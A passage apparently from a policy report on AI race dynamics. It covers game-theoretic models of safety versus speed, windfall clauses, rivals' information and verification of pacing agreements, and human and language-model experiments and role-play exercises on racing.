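Coming second could also bring large benefits, because a country can adopt what its rival built. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, with a shared cost of 1, raising the second country's payoff from 2 to more than 5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

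Governments act on what they think being first is worth, and they may never think their lead is large enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

Qian thinks that many supposed Chinese advantages are irrelevant or exaggerated. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite worries about researchers returning to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

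The value of being first matters because Amodei treats the lead over China as the limit on how much American companies can slow down. If no lead is ever large enough, the United States will never give up any of it to improve safety.

### Sharing the prize

Another way to weaken a race is to make winning worth less. A windfall clause would do this by making companies share any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and mainly considers the version in which every company knows the others' capabilities once the race is under way.

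In that version, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is enmity, as before. If the leader were any more careful, the second company would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

Suppose Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, so the leader's safety level is only 0.25. Suppose also that both companies value a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents, whichever company gives it. The table shows what happens as they pledge more of the prize.

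| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 60% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Five-sixths | 0% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The pledge helps because the follower loses less if the leader wins, so the follower has less reason to take risks in order to overtake. The leader does best by pledging just enough to reach complete safety. It gives up a third of the prize's value to avoid a 75 percent chance of losing everything. With these numbers, some pledge would benefit both companies as long as they valued a donated dollar at more than 20 cents.

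Companies can also sign a pledge before they know who is ahead. In the paper's main example of this, with two competitors, pledging everything benefits both if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With more competitors the race is more dangerous, and pledging everything would benefit them even if they valued a donated dollar at less than that.

The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would be bound alone. But a single refusal would block it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would have to sign as well as the American developers.

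The paper finds that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge once they learned who was ahead. But after a safe victory, the danger that made the pledge worthwhile is over. The winner in the example could then raise its payoff from 0.67 to 1 by keeping the money, and it might be powerful enough to stop the courts from enforcing the pledge.

A windfall clause also requires a prize that the winner can divide. A company can give away five-sixths of its profits, but a state that tried to do the same with a decisive military advantage couldn't expect its rival to feel safe about the part it kept. To reassure the rival, the state would have to share the technology or accept limits on its use.

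Observing what happens to the leader's gains after a rival matches its capability would help to distinguish a commercial prize from a strategic one. If the prize is commercial, customers can switch, so the leader has to cut its prices or improve its product. If it is strategic, the rival stays shut out even with an equally good model, because the leader has already used its head start to secure lasting control.

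So far, followers have been able to compete again after each advance. An early sign that this was changing would be a lag that grew, in months, with each generation of models while the followers' access to chips stayed the same. The possible increase to nine months in late 2026 doesn't meet that test, because the United States was tightening its limits on China's access to chips at the time.

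## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer

How hard a developer races depends on how far along it thinks its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more teams know about capabilities, including their own, the more dangerous the race becomes. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies restrain each other most easily when each can immediately see what the other is doing. Both results can be right, because the first concerns information about capabilities and the second concerns information about actions, and the players have different chances to act on what they learn.

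### How knowledge encourages gambling

The formula given earlier for the model by Armstrong and colleagues applies when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, where μ is the importance of skill and *e* is enmity, as before.

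| μ | *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, the exact risks are 0, 1/3 and 5/12. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, so a shortcut would endanger its own AI half the time. That risk is just enough to make both teams choose complete safety. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by taking shortcuts. In this case, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak.

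When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a second team close behind the leader. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the second team's is 1.4. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.1, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking, so the leader chooses 0.1 and accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster. A leader that knew only its own capability would have chosen 0.75. But if the second team's capability were 0.4, a leader that knew this would be completely safe, while one that didn't would still choose 0.75. Making capabilities public therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and in the top row the harm outweighs the benefit.

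The bottom row is an exception, because public knowledge is safer there than private knowledge. When μ is 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 halves the lead that a team needs to be completely safe in the public case, from 1 to 0.5, but lowers the capability it needs in the private case only from 2 to 1.5. The second row shows that low enmity isn't enough to produce this result if skill matters a great deal.

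Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more of what they know when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and otherwise keep it secret. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### How much a small lead decides

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and apply the model to two states racing for a dangerous military technology. A state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety level, but state 1 now wins with probability

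exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

*m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 73 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

In this model, two states that know they are exactly level choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. When *e* is 1, they are completely safe at *m* = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.5 at *m* = 4 and 0.2 at *m* = 10. Knowing that a race is close is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide it.

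Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning their own capability never makes states safer. If states also learn each other's capability, the race becomes more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high, and safer when decisiveness is low enough. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and *e* is 0.9, this added knowledge makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6. Even then, the harm may be small. For the same μ and *e*, Armstrong's formulas, which describe the most decisive race possible, give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether or not rivals' capabilities are public.

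The advantage of ignorance also depends on assuming that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's safety matters. If it matters as much as the winner's, the zero in the top left of the table becomes 50 percent, because each side bears only half of the danger its own shortcuts create. AI companies are closer to this version because they all have products in use at once.

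Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four cases from the Cold War and after:

- The Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that its factories were turning them out "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind and the country built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
- The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite within four months.
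- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.
- Most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind, and have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

The cases fit the theory, but four hand-picked examples aren't enough to test it. They mostly show how hard states raced, rather than how much safety they gave up. In the missile race, false information was also more of a problem than missing information, since an accurate count would have reassured Washington.

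The decisiveness of the AI race is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But companies that lose first place have usually regained it within weeks, and the loser keeps its customers, which suggests low enmity. The danger in the company race probably doesn't come from public scores. It would be more dangerous for two governments to learn that they were level if they expected AGI to settle which of them was dominant.

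### Seeing a rival stop

None of these models lets a player respond to what it sees, but in *Racing to Ruin* a company that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the rival takes some of the first company's profits and keeps adding to the danger.

In one of their examples, the hazard rate of disaster is a constant 1 as long as either company is racing. If the rates are annual, that is a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and both companies discount future profits at 10 percent. If both stop now, each company's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster, that falls to about 1.2 times. If one company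 stops but its rival never notices and keeps racing, the future profits of the company that stopped are worth about 0.7 times its current annual profit.

Stopping alone is better than endless racing only if the rival notices soon enough. In this example, the average delay has to be under 15 years. If it is longer, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster, which doesn't exist when each sees the other's actions immediately. Fifteen years is a generous limit, but it shrinks when the danger is less extreme or the companies are less patient. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 percent, it is about 28 months.

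When companies learn of each other's progress sooner, they don't race endlessly, but each still wants the other to stop first because the last to stop keeps a small lead. Quicker detection makes that lead worth less, so the companies hold out for less time.

### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

Slow news does more damage when companies also distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever it sees. (A perfectly sane company that thought the danger was slight would behave in the same way.)

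Suppose that in the example with a hazard of 1, each company thinks there is only an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. The table shows how the outcome changes as news travels faster.

| Average delay | What rational companies do |
|---|---|
| 40 months | Either stop immediately or race until disaster |
| 12 months | Race until disaster |
| 6 months | Find it worthwhile to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out |

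Shortening the delay before each company learns of its rival's progress first makes early stopping unworkable, then makes it possible again. With a 40-month delay, the two companies can plan to stop on the same day. Either could cheat by racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, but at this level of hazard few companies would survive that long. With a 12-month delay, waiting for proof is safe enough to be tempting, so neither company keeps to the plan. With a six-month delay, the companies no longer need to stop on the same day, because one that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow fairly soon.

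Even then, the guarantee is weak at this level of trust, because Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two rational companies race forever is about 90 percent. If each company thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of being rational, the bound would be below 1 percent.

When trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With the 40-month delay, this happens if each company thinks its rival has less than about a 7 percent chance of being rational. The threshold is this low only because the danger is so extreme that even a small chance of ending it is worth a lot. With the milder hazard of 0.6 and the 30 percent discount rate, companies need to be about 43 percent confident that their rival is rational, even if news takes only six months to arrive.

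### Models that rivals haven't seen

A company can also hide a decision to speed up, because it trains and uses new models before releasing them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag before a new model becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk.

Two companies developing AI at half speed would each be tempted to race in secret. If each saw the other's progress a year late, a company that cheated would gain a lead of half a year's full-speed progress before its rival noticed. The rival could then speed up too, but only to the same pace, so the lead would last until a disaster ended it.

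The table shows the longest lag at which the threat of renewed racing still keeps both companies pacing. It uses the numbers from the earlier example of this model, in which safety work advances at half speed.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.2 | 55 months |

The two cutoffs from that example still apply. If the danger is below 0.1, companies won't keep pacing however short the lag is, and if it is 0.25 or more, they can keep pacing however long the lag is. The lag matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

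### Capability, conduct and method

In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, players learn how capable a rival is before making their only choice, so the information can only help them decide whether to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, players learn what a rival has done and can still change what they do, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating.

In practice, the same evidence often shows both where a company stands in the race and whether it is keeping its commitments. A monthly test score for an unreleased model would show a rival how close the two companies were, which might encourage a gamble. A year of such scores would also show whether the company was keeping to any agreed pace. Publishing the scores would do more good if the companies had already agreed on a pace and could respond to a breach, and more harm if each was about to make one irreversible choice.

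Disclosure can also help rivals go faster by revealing how a company made its progress. None of these models includes that effect. Anthropic redacted METR's November report partly for this reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the material commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What companies can see in 2026

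Rivals can test any model a company sells, and outside organisations publish scores for these models. METR also evaluates some models before release, and in 2026 it published summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None of this shows a company's progress on the models it keeps private.

Some outsiders now see those models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. For the later report on Anthropic, the company gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

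That report gives a rough idea of the lag. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The oldest had finished three to four months before METR published its findings on 5 November. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a lag of four months would undermine pacing only near the bottom of the middle range. But Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which lets a company hide about twice as much progress in the same four months.

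Rivals would have taken longer to notice Anthropic's acceleration. It dated from about October 2025, and public models alone left room to doubt it, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even though Anthropic published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up about six weeks before METR's report, a competitor relying on published documents might have needed most of a year to learn of the change. That delay would be a serious weakness in any agreement to pace development.

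Outside evaluators can also contradict a company. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen evidence that competitors had not, including an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. It had also read five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. Competitors can't check most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

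This access depends on the company's consent. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies decide what to show it, and Anthropic invited it in. A company that meant to break an agreement could send the evaluators away. Their departure would warn its rivals within days if they had been there continuously, but not if they came only for occasional studies.

An evaluator that works inside several competitors holds the information each would most like to have about the others. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

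Leaks are faster but less reliable. Reporters soon learned of OpenAI's internal "code red" instruction. A leak like that reveals a decision to hurry, but a company would be unwise to slow down because of an unconfirmed report that its rival had. Researchers who change jobs also carry information, and California law makes it hard for companies to stop them from joining a competitor. They mostly bring knowledge of methods, which helps the new employer race and goes out of date once they leave their old one.

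### What one state can see of another

Governments can test each other's released models almost as easily as companies can, especially the Chinese models that anyone can download. They know much less about unreleased ones. METR's list of its 2026 work includes no study inside a Chinese developer, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' internal data.

Chips and data centres are easier to observe. A site with 100,000 advanced chips might use about 140 megawatts, including cooling, or roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Sales records and inspections could help establish how many chips a country has, although smuggling and small, scattered sites would make the count less certain.

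Counting a country's chips shows the most computing it could do, but not what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To know which, inspectors would need records of the work, perhaps kept by the chips, and would have to rerun samples of it to check that the records were accurate. This raises again the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, that inspectors who see enough to verify compliance may also see secrets.

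Chips are also a poor guide to the speed of progress. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A foreign government that tracked only training compute would have missed a doubling in the rate of progress. It could verify a ban on new data centres fairly well and a halt to large training runs less easily, but to verify an agreement to develop at a moderate pace, it would need evidence from inside the companies.

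Inspectors might not have to catch cheating immediately. In Gan's model of a pause agreement between two countries, a follower that starts six months behind needs about four to 12 months to catch up, depending on how much computing power it has and how long the pause has lasted. Inspectors who could find a large secret project within two months would leave the other country some time to respond.

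However, both governments would also learn how close the race was. If the United States discovered that China was one month behind instead of seven, it might cut safety to stay ahead, as the leader does in Armstrong's public case. An inspectorate could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each country was within the agreed limit. Both governments would then have to trust the inspectors without seeing the evidence, which would be difficult for states that don't trust each other.

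## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Most race models assume that players work out what is best for them and do it. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that players follow simple habits and copy the ones that earn more, so those habits spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) used this approach to model a race between AI developers. In two 2026 studies, people and AI models played a version of this race.

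### When unsafe development spreads

In this model, developers race in pairs through a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at speed *s*. The two share some income in every round. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a personal setback and loses all its earnings.

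Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, so the table leaves out that income. It also assumes that *s* is 1.5. Payoffs are per round and scaled so that two safe developers earn 1 each. Before allowing for setbacks, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each because they reach the prize sooner, and an unsafe developer that faces a safe one earns 3 because it takes the whole prize. The safe one gets nothing.

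| Chance of a setback, *p* | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe |

A habit spreads if it earns more than the other against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe developers average 0.5 against that mix and unsafe ones average 2.25 × (1 − *p*), so unsafe development spreads when *p* is below about 78 percent (in general, 1 − 1/(3*s*)). But developers would be better off if they were all safe whenever *p* is above 33 percent (in general, 1 − 1/*s*).

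Between these thresholds, imitation leads developers to an outcome that is worse for all of them. They face a prisoner's dilemma at 50 percent and a stag hunt at 70 percent, where a developer no longer gains by being the only unsafe one. Unsafe development still spreads in the stag hunt because a safe developer loses so much when it meets an unsafe one.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and a developer that only copies it from then on never catches up. Modest penalties don't help either. Han and colleagues include a chance that a developer is caught working unsafely and loses that round's income, but that loss is trivial compared with the prize. The thresholds stay the same even if the developer also loses its income in every later round.

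### Why one rule doesn't suit every race

A rule that enforced safety would make developers better off when *p* is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent it would change little, because safe development spreads without it. Below 33 percent it would make developers worse off by delaying a prize they could reach quickly at little risk.

Long races can have the opposite problem. The income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and conditional safety works better because there is time to respond to an unsafe rival. With the paper's main numbers and no monitoring, conditional safety can spread once *p* is above 25 percent, even though developers as a group earn more by being unsafe whenever *p* is below 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

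That advice rests on a narrow measure of welfare, because the model counts only what the developers earn. In one version the rivals share the harm from a setback, but no version counts harm to anyone outside the race. A government that counted it would want safety at lower values of *p*. The 25 percent threshold also depends on a payoff formula that leaves out the risk conditionally safe developers run when they copy an unsafe rival. Including that risk would raise the threshold to 50 percent, and without monitoring there would be no gap left to correct.

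Adding competitors to a short race widens the range of conditions in which unsafe development spreads even though the developers would be better off as a group if they developed safely. A single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

### People in the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the model's creators, tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

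In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, and tied players got 50 each.

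Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

Under these rules, a player can gain a lot from a little recklessness. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 tokens each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the player's chance of a setback is under 7 percent and their expected winnings are about 103 tokens. Even with a maximum of 90 percent, their expected winnings are about 99 tokens.

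Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but after the first round people chose unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels. They also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering six gambles, to influence how they played, but the gamble people chose did not predict this.

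The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In that condition people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two. However, this group played later than the others, and 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

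### Copying a rival and falling behind

The experiment's best-known results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions failed. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people to see what predicted an unsafe choice. The table gives results from the fullest regression, where a positive coefficient means that an unsafe choice was more likely.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Strength of evidence |
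|---|---|---|
| Rival chose unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | Strong (*p* = 0.002) |
| Being one step further ahead, if both last chose safe | −0.296 | Borderline (*p* = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of position if the player last chose unsafe | +0.466 | Moderate (*p* = 0.011) |
| Player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1) |

(Here *p* is the usual measure of statistical significance, not the chance of a setback.)

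The first coefficient means that a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe to about 65 percent. Being one step further behind would raise an even chance to about 57 percent.

The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is much weaker than the study's title suggests. The effect of position shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. The effect also applies only when both players have just chosen safe. When a player has just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, being further ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression that gives position a single effect also finds no sign that falling behind increases unsafe play. The effect of position on risk-taking is hard to isolate because unsafe choices themselves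 put players ahead.

The copying result is firmer but not certain. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe choice falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose unsafe anyway. An experiment in which a computer chose the rival's moves at random could separate the two explanations.

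If people do copy unsafe rivals, one careless company could make others less careful even if their managers dislike risk. That would fit the exceptions for rivals in the companies' own safety policies. It would also be a reason to hope that visible restraint could spread, as in the models where companies respond to each other.

### From the laboratory to a company

A player who causes a setback in this experiment loses their own earnings and nobody else's, whereas companies in a race could share the harm from a disaster. Players therefore had a stronger reason to be careful than those companies would, yet they chose the unsafe option more than half the time. In this respect, the experiment may understate how much risk companies would take.

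Losing is also safe in the experiment. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and a rival always chooses unsafe, a player who matches the rival in every round ties and expects about 7 tokens. A player who starts safe and then matches the rival finishes half a step behind and loses the prize, but keeps about 17 tokens. A company that came second in a race to AGI would not be protected from the winner's mistakes in this way.

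The stakes were small. The prize of 100 tokens was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. The participants, who were 28 on average, had two minutes for each choice. Executives have advisers, boards, customers and far more to lose, which might make them more careful. But people who have spent years trying to build AGI first might also care more about winning, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

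In patent-race models, a firm that falls far behind may drop out to save money. Participants in the experiment could not save money by dropping out, because they would forfeit their pay and unsafe moves cost nothing up front. The experiment therefore tests whether participants who fall behind choose unsafe moves, but not whether they would drop out.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Each of seven models played against copies of itself, producing 60 sequences of choices per model. The researchers compared these with 340 sequences from the human experiment.

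Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was close to that of people, at 54 percent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

The table shows how often players chose unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The first row comes from an updated version of the evolutionary model with a fourth habit, choosing unsafe first and then copying the rival. The human figures exclude the first round.

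| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People hardly responded to a change in risk that the evolutionary model predicted would move almost everyone from unsafe to safe choices. The model fit human behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that players experiment a lot and barely favour the habits that earn more. Claude Opus 5 behaved more as the model had originally predicted, choosing the unsafe option almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

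People also varied more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns, and people produced all 11. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, as did 93 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 5. But about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the 11.

An AI model can match the human average without behaving like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its rival's last choice did little to predict its next one. In a statistical model that predicted each choice from five facts about the game, the rival's last choice carried 48 percent of the weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

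Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore be very different under another prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this closely only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do much better. Five of the seven were small, cheap models, so the results are weak evidence of how the most capable systems of 2026 would behave.

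When a model races against a copy of itself and both behave identically, neither gets ahead. Claude Opus 5 was so consistent that the researchers could learn nothing about how it would respond to being ahead or behind.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. Unsafe play showed no steady trend as the number of companies grew, although the evolutionary model suggests it should become more common.

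| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The experiment is a poor test of whether more competitors make a race less safe. Changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind. Without a persona, it chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only three percentage points. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's executive as risk-seeking, the pattern reversed and leaders were the least safe. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because a company that often chooses the unsafe option is likely to be in the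 lead already.

### Role-play with companies and states

Role-play exercises are less controlled than laboratory games but offer richer choices. Players can negotiate, spy, regulate or break promises, and they may know a lot about AI policy. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising run between September 2020 and July 2024.

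In the basic design, two teams play states and two play technology companies, such as Google or Tencent. In each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI technologies to research. A facilitator then reveals and resolves all the moves together. Companies and governments are both players, so they can pursue different goals, which most formal race models cannot represent.

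Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. Teams could delay a deployment because of safety concerns, but none did. They often made agreements and often broke them.

The racing is weak evidence of how real developers would behave, because the designers wanted to create race-like conditions and teach players about catastrophic risks. The rules also allow companies to pull ahead of governments that do little, so a game in which companies lead partly reflects the designers' view of the world. No team delayed a deployment, which is more informative because the rules allowed delays. But a team that causes a disaster in a game loses only the game, and its players may want to see what the next technology does.

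The evidence comes from the recollections of three senior facilitators who also co-wrote the paper. An expert led them through structured questions, which helps, but they may remember dramatic betrayals better than dull agreements that lasted. Counting how many agreements players made in each game, and how many they kept, would provide much stronger evidence.

### Role-play with a government

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise scenario called Two Moonshots. According to another RAND report on the exercise series, participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security.

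The participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. They have to recommend a response.

Their advice depended on what they believed about AGI's rewards and risks. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

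RAND's formal model similarly compares the prize with the shared harm. The exercise showed that people given the same briefing in the same room can disagree about which is larger.

The exercise can't show whether restraint would work, because nobody plays China. Neither an offer of an understanding nor a decision to accelerate gets a response. It also isn't a fair test of whether governments would take over from companies, since the scenario begins with a Chinese state project and an American company asking for help.

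The sessions are also short. Girven, describing the wider series for RAND, says each lasts two hours and the team had run 52 across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people per session. The players included policymakers and industry leaders, who are closer to the real decision-makers than the laboratory participants were, but they were advising on an imaginary crisis and would not be held accountable for their advice.

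Participants in Two Moonshots often suggested investing more capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a company had built AGI and how long its advantage would last. Without that ability, officials deciding how hard to race would have to rely on claims from the company asking for their support.

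## Whether companies can slow down without a binding rule

The participants in the laboratory races had no way to agree on a speed limit and enforce it. AI companies might find a way, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a call for slower progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan's company model published two months later, compares what one company can achieve by slowing down alone with what a common rule would achieve.

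### Three companies and a shared danger

Gan's model begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies develop AI over this period, each with its own chips and computing power that doubles every six months. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so each company chooses only the share for capability research, which it sets once.

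Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But a slow company also spends more months running systems that could already cause a disaster. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of going slowly outweighs this added risk.

A disaster at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no disaster, every company keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as its business. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three.

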